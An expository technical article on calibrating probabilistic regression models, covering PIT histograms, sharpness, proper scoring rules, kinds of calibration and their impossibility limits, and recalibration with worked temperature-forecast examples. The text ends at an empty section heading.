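# Calibration of probabilistic regression models by distribution matching, and its limits as a safety criterion

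## What a probabilistic regression model predicts, and what makes it calibrated

Regression predicts a number from other measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or tomorrow's highest temperature from today's weather readings. An ordinary regression model outputs a single number, while a probabilistic one outputs a probability distribution over the values that number might take. A probabilistic model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. An electricity company deciding how much power to hold in reserve for a hot day needs a probabilistic model, because the chance of extreme heat matters more to it than the best single guess.

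### The predictive distribution

Suppose a model reads each evening's weather measurements, the input x, and outputs a predictive distribution for the next day's maximum temperature y. Tonight it outputs a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The mean is the centre of the forecast. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared (here 4), measures its spread.

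The cumulative distribution function, written F, gives the predicted probability that the outcome will be at or below a given temperature. For tonight's forecast, F(21) = 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance of a maximum of 21°C or less. The inverse of F gives the quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, the temperature at which F reaches 0.9, is 22.6°C, and the 0.1 quantile is 17.4°C. The range between them is the central 80% prediction interval.

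One day cannot show whether "80%" was the right figure, since the temperature simply lands inside the interval or outside it. The figure becomes testable over many days, through coverage:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside their predicted intervals) / (number of forecasts)

Intervals stated at 80% should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, but often they don't. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) begin by observing that the share of outcomes inside a Bayesian model's 90% intervals may differ from 90%, because the model's assumptions are wrong or its computations are approximate.

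Coverage depends on which interval one picks. The probability integral transform (PIT) avoids the choice. It is the predicted cumulative probability at the value that occurred:

PIT = F(y)

If tomorrow's maximum turns out to be 21°C, the PIT is 0.69. A PIT near 0 means that the day was much colder than forecast, and a PIT near 1 that it was much hotter. When outcomes really are random draws from the predicted distributions, the PIT is at most p exactly when the outcome is at or below the p-quantile, which happens with probability p. The PIT values then spread evenly between 0 and 1. That even spread is quantile calibration: for every p between 0 and 1,

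(share of forecasts with F(y) ≤ p) → p as the number of forecasts grows.

Every central interval then has correct coverage. For example, the 80% interval contains the outcome when the PIT lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces the transform back at least to 1933, and its use for judging forecasts to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Dawid's "prequential" (predictive sequential) theory rests on the principle that a judge of forecasts should look only at the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, whatever method produced the forecasts. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) retells one of Dawid's examples, a Chicago weather forecaster who gave 2,820 rain probabilities between 1972 and 1976. Grouping the days by stated probability and counting how often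 it rained in each group was enough to show that the forecaster was well calibrated, without knowing how the forecaster arrived at the numbers. A neural network's forecasts can be judged in the same way.

### Ten forecasts checked by hand

The table shows the temperature model's forecasts for ten days, each a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2°C. The fourth column gives the observed temperature minus the forecast mean, in standard deviations. The PIT is the standard normal cumulative distribution function evaluated at that value.

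| Day | Forecast mean (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Miss in standard deviations | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | −2.0 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 23 | 26 | 1.5 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 21 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 17 | 16 | −0.5 | 0.309 |
| 7 | 16 | 18 | 1.0 | 0.841 |
| 8 | 19 | 14 | −2.5 | 0.006 |
| 9 | 22 | 26 | 2.0 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 24 | 21.5 | −1.25 | 0.106 |

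A PIT histogram sorts these values into bins of equal width. With five bins, a calibrated model would put about two values in each. The counts here are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which form a U. Too many outcomes fall in the tails of their forecasts, which indicates overconfidence, meaning that the predictive distributions are too narrow. Gneiting and colleagues interpret a hump in the middle as a sign that the distributions are too wide, and a slope to one side as a sign of bias. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that a forecast standard deviation three quarters of the correct one is enough to produce a U-shaped histogram.

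A reliability diagram uses the same ten values to plot each stated level p against the share of outcomes that fell at or below the p-quantile. A calibrated model's points follow the diagonal. The last column shows the same calculation with every standard deviation doubled to 4°C.

| Stated level | Share of outcomes at or below it | Same, with standard deviation 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
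| 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% |

The overconfident model's curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. Its 80% intervals contained five of the ten outcomes. Doubling the standard deviations brings the curve much closer to the diagonal. This adjustment is the simplest case of recalibration, which means correcting a trained model.

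Ten days are too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have seven or more of ten PIT values in the two outer bins about one time in eighteen. Real checks use hundreds or thousands of forecasts, and Gneiting and colleagues find ten or twenty bins generally adequate.

### Sharpness

A forecaster can pass this check without distinguishing one case from another. Gneiting and colleagues simulated outcomes for 10,000 days. Each day's outcome was normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean that varied from day to day, also with variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster knew each day's mean and issued the true distribution. A "climatological" forecaster issued the long-run distribution, with variance 2, every day. Both had flat PIT histograms. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes, and the climatological forecaster's covered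 90.7%.

The ideal and climatological forecasters differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated their predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Sharpness alone does not make a model good, since any model can be made sharp by having it predict a tiny variance.

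The principle has a gap, as its authors point out. When the constraint is quantile calibration, forecasts can be sharper than the true distributions. Suppose that the true standard deviation is 4°C on half of all days and 1°C on the other half. Their construction then yields forecasts with standard deviations of about 3.2°C and 1.6°C and a perfectly flat PIT histogram. The forecasts are too narrow on the volatile days and too wide on the steady ones, but these errors cancel in the histogram. The two forecast variances add up to 12.5, while the true ones add up to 17. The authors conjecture that the principle holds under sufficiently strict calibration, and stronger kinds than quantile calibration exist.

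### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in a single number. It assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Under a proper rule, forecasters can't expect to lower their penalty by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe.

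The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability density at the outcome. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it equals

NLL = ½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows with the forecast's standard deviation, and the third grows with the error measured in standard deviations. The NLL is 1.74 on day 1 and 6.11 on day 5, when the error is three standard deviations. The average over the ten days is 3.04. Doubling all the standard deviations lowers it to 2.66, so the NLL reflects the same overconfidence as the histogram.

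The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution function with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here 1{y ≤ t} is 1 when the outcome is at or below t and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The second form takes the average distance between a draw and the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between two draws. On day 1 these are 1.79°C and 1.13°C, so the score is 0.66°C. On day 5 the score is 4.87°C. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast that is a single number it reduces to the absolute error. It is also more robust than the NLL, whose penalty for a normal forecast grows with the square of the miss, so that a few large misses can dominate the average.

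The ideal forecaster in the simulation has the best score on both measures, with an NLL of 1.41 against 1.75 for the climatological forecaster and a CRPS of 0.56 against 0.78. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (2026) proves that the expected score is the sum of calibration error, lack of sharpness, and the randomness that remains even when the true distribution is known. The climatological forecaster has no calibration error, so the whole difference of 0.34 in NLL comes from information about the day that its forecast does not use. Because the score is a sum, a model can reach a good total through sharpness while its calibration stays poor.

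### Networks that output a variance

Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994 what is still the standard way to get a predictive distribution from a neural network. The network has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), both of which depend on the input. Statisticians call noise whose size varies with the input heteroscedastic, and so this is a heteroscedastic network. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the normal NLL, summed over the training examples. Without the constant, each example contributes

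loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

With the mean held fixed, the derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to σ² is (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴), where the residual r = y − μ(x) is the outcome minus the predicted mean. The derivative is zero at σ² = r², so the best variance for an example is its own squared residual. If many training days resemble each other and the network has to give them all similar outputs, the best shared variance is their average squared residual, which is a sensible estimate of the noise.

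A large network is under no such constraint and can fit its mean to every training point, including the noise. The residual then goes to zero, leaving only the term ½ log σ², which has no lower limit. Each tenfold cut in the standard deviation lowers the loss by another 2.3, so training keeps shrinking the variance. The variance is then too small for new data. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1°C and misses a new day by 2°C, the miss is twenty standard deviations and the NLL is about 199, whereas a realistic standard deviation of 2°C would have given 2.1. This is consistent with the NLL being a proper score, because properness concerns the expected score on fresh outcomes, while training minimizes the score on outcomes the mean has already been fitted to.

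Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues conclude in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the loss is ill-posed for an infinitely flexible model, because no best solution exists without some penalty on the complexity of the mean. But even a slight penalty can cause the opposite failure, in which the network predicts the same mean for every input and treats all variation in the data as noise, captured by its variance output.

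How much the variances shrink in practice depends on how long training runs. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its average error was a respectable 4.9 years, but its NLL on test data was 27.4, with a standard error of 14.9 over three training runs. Multiplying all its variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, lowered the NLL to 3.37. The same correction lowered the NLL from 281 to −1.94 for one molecular energy, but only from 0.68 to 0.55 for Californian house prices, probably because training there stopped early, before the network could fit its training points exactly. Even with shrunken variances, the networks often still ranked inputs correctly from less to more uncertain and had only the scale wrong.

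Much of the earlier work tried to solve the problem by changing the loss. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that the normal NLL divides each example's influence on the mean by its predicted variance, so the network learns little from the examples it fits badly. Their network failed to fit a simple sine wave after ten million updates, while one trained on squared error fit it in a hundred thousand. They reweight the loss to give the badly fitted examples more influence. Jordahn and colleagues mostly did not have this problem when they let the mean finish training, and suspect that others stopped too early. The reweighting also does little to reduce overconfidence. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested it and a second modified loss on networks that infer the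 hidden parameters of a simulation. The networks stayed overconfident with both losses, and the reweighting closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood to a method that computes its residuals on data not used to train the mean. The choice of data for fitting the variance seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Tomorrow's temperature can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. Evenings with identical readings are still followed by different temperatures, and a longer record of such evenings would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when the training data include only three evenings like this one, too few to establish what usually follows. More data could remove this second kind of uncertainty.

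The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. As *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring additional features can lower it, and a cloud-cover reading might do so here. Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations. All training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while the outcome at the second depends on a hidden bit that has no effect on the data at the first. More data from the first location cannot reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation at the second removes it. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty still holds if "more data" may come from anywhere, but Young objects that in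 practice researchers nearly always mean more data of the same kind. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that two terms cannot cover all the concepts researchers use them for. The rough distinction is still useful for regression because it indicates what to expect of a variance output.

That output learns the aleatoric part. Seitzer and colleagues define it so: the input-dependent variance is the size of the noise around the true mean. What the loss actually fits is slightly different, since the network has only residuals to go by, and Jordahn and colleagues describe the variance as absorbing all the remaining error and treating it as aleatoric. For fresh outcomes at an input x,

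expected squared residual = noise variance + (error of the predicted mean)²

If the noise has a standard deviation of 2°C and the predicted mean is off by 1.5°C, the expected squared residual is 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and a variance output fitted to held-out days of this kind would give a standard deviation of 2.5°C. The predicted variance therefore includes error in the predicted mean, but only at inputs where there are outcomes to compare with that mean. An evening unlike any in the data has no residuals, so no term in the loss determines what variance the network will output for it.

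## Weaker and stronger kinds of calibration

Errors that cancel in a PIT histogram can still be dangerous. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* gives the example of a self-driving car whose predictive distributions are too narrow in heavy fog and too wide in clear weather. Stricter kinds of calibration require forecasts to match outcomes within smaller sets of cases, where fewer errors can cancel. The strictest kind requires every forecast to be correct, but without assumptions about how outcomes behave, no finite amount of data can establish that a model meets this requirement.

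### Seven definitions

In the table, X is the input, Y is the outcome, and F is the cumulative distribution function the model predicts for X. P is the probability over randomly chosen cases.

| Kind | Condition |
|---|---|
| Marginal | the average of F(t) over all cases equals P(Y ≤ t), for every value t |
| Quantile | P(F(Y) ≤ p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Threshold | P(Y ≤ t, given F(t)) = F(t), for every t |
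| Distribution | P(Y ≤ t, given F) = F(t), for every t |
| Group | P(F(Y) ≤ p, given that X is in S) = p, for every p and every group S on a list chosen in advance |
| Local | the same, where the groups are all balls of inputs that contain at least a share δ of the cases |
| Individual | P(Y ≤ t, given X = x) = F(t), for every t and almost every input x |

For the temperature model, threshold calibration requires, for example, that the maximum be 21°C or less for 70% of the evenings when the model gave that outcome a 70% chance. Distribution calibration applies to evenings when the model issued exactly the same distribution, such as a normal with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. Group calibration might require a uniform PIT in winter and in summer separately. Local calibration requires a uniform PIT among evenings with similar readings, because a ball is the set of inputs within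 some distance of a centre. Individual calibration requires the right distribution for each exact set of readings.

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) works out how most of these kinds of calibration relate, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) extends the results to counts and categories. The names vary between authors. Both papers call a uniform PIT "probabilistic calibration" and use "quantile calibration" for a stricter property, which conditions on the predicted quantile. They also leave out the kinds that refer to the input, in keeping with Dawid's principle that an evaluation should use only the forecasts and outcomes.

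### A uniform PIT without a single correct forecast

The "unfocused" forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues shows that the PIT can be uniform even when every forecast is wrong. Like the ideal forecaster in the same simulation, it knows each day's mean μ, but it tosses a coin and forecasts an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up by 1 (heads) or down by 1 (tails).

Take a case with μ = 0. After heads, the median of the forecast is 0.5, and the outcome falls at or below it with probability 0.69. After tails, the median is −0.5 and the probability is 0.31. The two average to 0.5, as they should for a median. The same happens at every level. Let x be the p-quantile of the forecast after heads, and Φ the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so that

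p = ½ [Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]

The forecast after tails has the same shape but is one unit further left, so its p-quantile is x − 1. The outcome falls at or below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), whose average is p.

The central intervals are also correct for each forecast separately. After heads, the 90% interval runs from −1.34 to 2.34 and contains 90% of outcomes. But 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above it, while the forecast gives 5% for each. After tails, the 9% and 1% are swapped. An electricity company that prepares for the hottest 5% of outcomes would prepare for the wrong level every day.

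This forecaster is not marginally calibrated, because the pooled outcomes have a variance of 2 and samples from the pooled forecasts have a variance of 2.5. However, a forecaster can be marginally calibrated without being quantile calibrated. Gneiting and Resin construct a "lopsided" forecaster that knows the true distribution but moves probability across its median, up in half the cases and down in the rest. With their setting of 0.7, each forecast puts either 15% or 85% of its probability below the true median. These errors cancel in the pooled forecasts, but 29% of outcomes fall at or below the 0.15 quantile, rather than 15%. Reversing the sign of every predicted mean can also preserve marginal calibration.

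A model can pass both checks and still be wrong. In another of Gneiting and Resin's examples, the outcome falls in one of three bands (0 to 1, 1 to 2, or 2 to 3) and is uniformly distributed within that band. The forecaster issues each of three forecasts equally often.

| Forecast for the three bands | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
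| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Both columns average to a third for each band, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. The PIT is also uniform. For instance, the outcome falls at or below the forecast's 0.25 quantile with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 40% under the three forecasts, which average to 25%. But threshold calibration fails, because the first forecast gives a 62.5% chance of an outcome of at most 1.5, while the true chance is 55%.

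### Which kinds imply which

The implications between the kinds are:

- individual → distribution → threshold → marginal
- distribution → quantile
- threshold → quantile, under the conditions below
- individual → group and local → quantile, provided the whole population counts as one of the groups

Individual calibration implies distribution calibration. If outcomes follow the forecast at every input, they also follow it across all inputs that share a forecast. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) proved in *Distribution Calibration for Regression* that distribution calibration implies quantile calibration. All cases with the same forecast have the same predicted p-quantile, and under distribution calibration their outcomes fall at or below it with probability p. Averaging over the forecasts leaves p unchanged. Quantile calibration does not imply distribution calibration, because the probability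 can average to p across forecasts while differing from p for particular forecasts.

Threshold calibration implies quantile calibration if every predicted cumulative distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing on the same interval, and the forecaster chooses from a countable set of distributions. Gneiting and Resin suspect that countability is unnecessary but have not proved it. A network that outputs normal distributions meets both conditions, since a normal distribution covers the whole number line and a computer can represent only finitely many means and variances. The implication can fail when outcomes are discrete. Resin and colleagues give an example with three possible values in which a forecaster has threshold calibration but not quantile calibration. With only two possible values, quantile, threshold and distribution calibration are equivalent, and only marginal calibration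 is weaker.

Threshold calibration does not imply distribution calibration. Resin and colleagues give an example with six equally frequent forecasts, two of which give the lowest value a 40% chance. That value occurs 60% of the time after one of these forecasts and 20% of the time after the other. Threshold calibration still holds at this value because it only requires forecasts that give the same probability to be correct on average, and the average here is 40%. Distribution calibration fails because the two forecasts give different probabilities to other values, so each has to match its own outcomes.

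Conditioning on only part of a forecast can also make a good forecaster look bad. The ideal forecaster predicts a variance of 1 every day, so grouping the cases by predicted variance puts them all in one group. The outcomes in that group have a variance of 2 because the means also vary. Gneiting and Resin use this example to show that distribution calibration does not imply this kind of calibration for the variance. A fair check compares the predicted variance with the squared distance of each outcome from its own predicted mean.

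Stronger kinds of calibration are harder to check. A PIT histogram is enough to check quantile calibration, while threshold calibration needs a reliability diagram for every threshold. Resin and colleagues consider distribution calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check in regression. A network with continuous outputs almost never predicts the same distribution twice, so there is usually only one outcome to compare with each forecast. Kernel tests address this problem by comparing cases with similar forecasts.

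### The constant forecaster

Even a distribution-calibrated forecaster can be badly wrong for particular inputs. Suppose half of all inputs are quiet, with outcomes from N(0, 1), and half are noisy, with outcomes from N(0, 9), a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A constant forecaster, like the climatological one, predicts the pooled distribution, ½N(0, 1) + ½N(0, 9), for every input. Its 90% interval is about ±3.85.

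| Inputs | Correct 90% interval | Constant forecaster's interval | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | ±1.64 | ±3.85 | 99.99% |
| Noisy | ±4.93 | ±3.85 | 80.0% |
| All | | ±3.85 | 90.0% |

Distribution calibration requires that the outcomes of all cases given the same forecast follow that forecast. The constant forecaster gives every case the pooled distribution of outcomes, so it is distribution-calibrated. By the implications above, it also has threshold, quantile and marginal calibration. In *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, Roth makes the same point about predictions of the mean. A constant prediction of the overall average is calibrated even though it ignores every feature of the input.

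Someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes therefore cannot find any miscalibration. A proper score also does not separate the constant forecaster very clearly from an ideal one. The constant forecaster has an expected CRPS of 1.195, compared with 1.128 for a forecaster who issues the correct distribution for each half. This 6% difference is due entirely to the constant forecaster's lack of sharpness, yet outcomes in the noisy half fall outside its 90% interval twice as often as they should.

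The constant forecaster's probabilities are correct for anyone who cannot tell quiet inputs from noisy ones. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it is the true distribution of the outcome given that information. Every such forecast is distribution-calibrated. The constant forecast is ideal when the body of information is empty, but a user who knows that the input is noisy would be wrong to rely on the stated 90%.

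### Why data cannot certify individual calibration

Individual calibration would rule out the constant forecaster, but Zhao, Ma and Ermon proved in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) that no test on a finite data set can certify that a forecaster is individually calibrated. Their proof assumes that no single input has positive probability, as with continuous measurements, so no input occurs twice in the data.

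In the noisy world, each outcome is a random draw from the true distribution at its input. In a fixed world, a single outcome is drawn in advance from that distribution for every possible input, and the input always produces that outcome. Because inputs never repeat, a data set from a randomly built fixed world is statistically identical to one from the noisy world. A test's probability of approving a model in the noisy world therefore equals its average probability of approving that model over the fixed worlds. So in at least one fixed world, the test approves the model at least as often as it does in the noisy world.

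In that fixed world the model is wrong at every input. It predicts a spread-out distribution where only one outcome is possible, so the PIT at each input is always the same number instead of being uniformly distributed. Zhao and colleagues measure the error as the area between the cumulative distribution function of the PIT and that of a uniform variable. This area is at least 1/4 when the PIT never varies. A model with an error of at least 1/4 at every input can therefore pass the test as readily as one with no error. No training method can guarantee individual calibration either, because the guarantee would amount to a test.

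A similar argument rules out a test of calibration for every group above a given size. In the fixed world, one can split the inputs into those with a PIT of at least 0.5 and those with a PIT below 0.5. One of these groups must contain at least half the cases, and all its outcomes fall on the same side of the predicted median.

One objection to the fixed world is that its outcomes jump arbitrarily between almost identical inputs. If similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, outcomes at nearby inputs can replace the missing repeated observations at a single input. Zhao and colleagues accept that this assumption would help, but note that it is usually hard to verify and becomes less useful as the number of input measurements grows.

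### Randomised forecasts

Zhao and colleagues propose randomising the forecast instead. The model's predictive distribution depends on both the input x and a random number r between 0 and 1. Individual calibration means that the PIT at each input is uniform when both r and the outcome vary.

A sufficient condition for this version is that the predicted cumulative probability at the outcome equals r, which can be tested with a single outcome per input. If r is 0.9, for example, the outcome should lie at the 0.9 quantile of the forecast. The test measures the share of held-out cases in which the predicted cumulative probability differs from r by more than a chosen tolerance. With 1,000 cases, the observed share exceeds the true share by more than 3.9 percentage points at most 5% of the time.

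But randomised individual calibration is a much weaker condition. The unfocused forecaster satisfies it, because its coin toss supplies the randomness and the calculation above works for every μ. A temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 1,000°C also very nearly satisfies it if the mean is drawn at random from an equally wide normal distribution. Averaging the random forecasts for an input into one distribution removes the property.

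Zhao and colleagues therefore train the network on a weighted sum of the calibration condition and the NLL, which rewards sharpness. When they predicted crime rates from neighbourhood features, putting more weight on calibration lowered the calibration error in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data, but it also widened the forecasts and worsened the NLL. Recalibrating the models after training improved calibration on average but not in the worst groups.

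They also simulated a bank that approves customers by predicted creditworthiness. When customers learned to apply where the bank overestimated them, the bank did better with randomised forecasts, which left fewer systematic errors to exploit. When customers applied at random, the bank did worse with randomised forecasts. Randomisation is therefore attractive mainly when people exploit a model's errors. The method also suits outcomes that the input almost determines, because forecasts of noisy outcomes must become very wide to meet the condition.

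### Coverage for every input

One might hope that intervals are easier to get right than whole distributions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, with a 95% interval. If the intervals are correct only on average over patients, they could fail for every patient under 25, as long as older patients have coverage above 95%. Conditional coverage excludes this by requiring

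P(Y is in the interval, given X = x) ≥ 95% for almost every x

A method is distribution-free if its guarantee holds whatever distribution the data come from. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that a distribution-free method with conditional coverage must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. This is because the method cannot rule out a sudden change in the outcomes at exactly that input.

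Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method can meet this requirement trivially by raising its overall coverage. If it misses at most 0.5% of all outcomes, it misses at most 5% in any tenth of the population, even if all the misses fall there. In general, an overall miss rate of at most αδ guarantees a miss rate of at most α in every such group. The paper's main theorem is that no distribution-free method does essentially better.

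How much this widens the intervals depends on the noise. For normal noise of constant size, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals (±2.81 standard deviations instead of ±1.96). For the quiet and noisy inputs above, guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group of half the population requires 95% coverage overall. The constant forecaster's 95% interval is ±4.93, which is exactly what the noisy inputs need for 90% coverage, but the quiet ones need only ±1.64. The guarantee holds, but the user cannot tell from the interval which inputs are noisy.

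Like individual calibration, conditional coverage can be achieved under smoothness assumptions. Barber and colleagues cite a large literature on achieving it this way as the amount of data tends to infinity, but they set it aside because they want guarantees for finite samples. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reports that other researchers have proved similar impossibility results for inference on the conditional mean and median, and that there are now several lines of work on relaxed versions of conditional coverage.

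### Group and local calibration

Group calibration avoids the impossibility results by fixing a list of groups in advance. If the quiet inputs and the noisy inputs are each on the list, the constant forecaster fails. Roth describes such guarantees as ranging from those a constant prediction can satisfy, when the list is empty, to those only the perfect model can satisfy, when the list contains every possible subset and no error is tolerated.

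For interval coverage, the simplest method is split conformal prediction, applied to each group separately. One holds out n cases from the group, computes the absolute residual of each, and sorts them. The half-width of the interval is the residual with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. A new case's residual is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 held-out cases. With exactly 19, the half-width is the largest residual, and with fewer, the rank exceeds n and the interval is infinite. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, which require about 19,000 cases even if the cases are spread evenly. Twenty characteristics require about 20 million.

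Calibration is also less precise for small groups. Roth allows an error proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of the population, because the error in estimates from the data grows at the same rate. With 10,000 held-out cases, the standard error of a measured 90% coverage is 0.3 percentage points for the whole population and 3 points for a group that makes up 1% of it.

Using overlapping groups can reduce the amount of data needed. Roth adds one correction per group to the model's prediction and fits all the corrections together. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics then need 40 corrections, whereas calibrating every combination separately would take about a million calibrations. In Roth's bound for predictions of the mean, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers the people with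 each characteristic but not those with a particular combination.

Local calibration removes the need to name the groups. Barber and colleagues study it for coverage, requiring it in every ball of inputs that holds at least a share δ of the population. Their method takes all the large enough groups that contain the new input, computes the half-width each would need, and uses the largest. This is cautious, because the whole population is always one of the groups and so the interval is never narrower than the one the whole population needs. With the groups "quiet", "noisy" and "all", the method would widen the interval for noisy inputs to ±4.93 but leave the interval for quiet inputs at ±3.85. Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute the largest half-width efficiently for balls.

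The amount of data needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the collection of groups. This dimension is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way, and it equals d + 1 for balls in a space of d measurements. Under a slightly stronger form of the requirement, no method beats the trivial solution if d is at least 2n + 1. If the VC dimension is far below δn / (log n)², the method's intervals come close to those one would construct around the same predictions with full knowledge of the residuals.

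With ten measurements and δ = 0.1, the VC dimension is 11. The threshold is about 12 for 10,000 held-out cases, which is not enough, and about 520 for a million. With a thousand measurements, the threshold needs about two million cases just to match the VC dimension. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. No number of cases extends the guarantee to inputs outside the support, since a ball with no data in it never reaches the share δ.

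## Recalibrating a finished model and scoring the result

Doubling every standard deviation improved the ten temperature forecasts, but the factor of two was a guess. Recalibration methods estimate the correction from data held out from training. They adjust only the model's output, so they work with any model that predicts a distribution.

### Fitting a map to held-out PIT values

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the predicted probabilities directly. If only 75% of held-out outcomes fall at or below the model's 0.9 quantiles, then "90%" has meant 75% in practice, and the method changes the label to 75%. It does this at every level, in three steps:

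1. Compute the PIT, F(y), for each held-out case.
2. Fit an increasing function R that gives, for each level p, the share of held-out PIT values at or below p.
3. For each new input, replace the predicted cumulative distribution function F(t) with R(F(t)).

If R(p) is exactly the probability that a PIT is at most p, and R is continuous and strictly increasing, the corrected PIT values are uniform:

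P(R(F(Y)) ≤ p) = P(F(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(p)) = R(R⁻¹(p)) = p

Suppose that the temperature model has 20 held-out days, with these PIT values in increasing order:

0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.56, 0.63, 0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.998

Fifteen of the 20 PIT values are at or below 0.90, so R(0.90) = 0.75. Tonight's forecast is again normal with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. It gives a 90% chance that the temperature will be at most 22.6°C, and the corrected forecast gives 75%. R reaches 0.9 at the eighteenth-smallest PIT value, 0.98, so the corrected 0.9 quantile is the original 0.98 quantile, 24.1°C.

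| Quantile | Original forecast | Level at which R reaches it | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.4°C | 0.03 | 16.2°C |
| 0.5 | 20.0°C | 0.56 | 20.3°C |
| 0.9 | 22.6°C | 0.98 | 24.1°C |

The 80% interval grows from 5.1°C to 7.9°C, and the median rises slightly. The map can therefore change a forecast's shape as well as its width.

Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting R by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared distance from the points. Here the points already increase, so the function passes through all of them. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) note in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* that this function is the cumulative distribution of the held-out PIT values. Because it is a step function, the corrected forecast puts all its probability on 20 separate temperatures, and the NLL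 is infinite for any outcome between them. The forecast also gives zero probability to temperatures above 25.8°C, the original 0.998 quantile. Joining the steps with straight lines or a smooth curve restores a density.

After the correction, the 20 held-out days have evenly spaced PIT values by construction, so a perfect reliability diagram on those days is not evidence that the method worked. Kuleshov and colleagues advise checking calibration on a third data set. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) likewise warns that isotonic recalibration of predicted means guarantees calibration only on the sample used for the fit.

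Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight small public data sets. They measured calibration error by adding up the squared gaps between stated levels and observed shares. Recalibrating an approximately Bayesian neural network lowered this error on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it lowered the error on six and raised it slightly on the other two.

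### Variances unrelated to the errors

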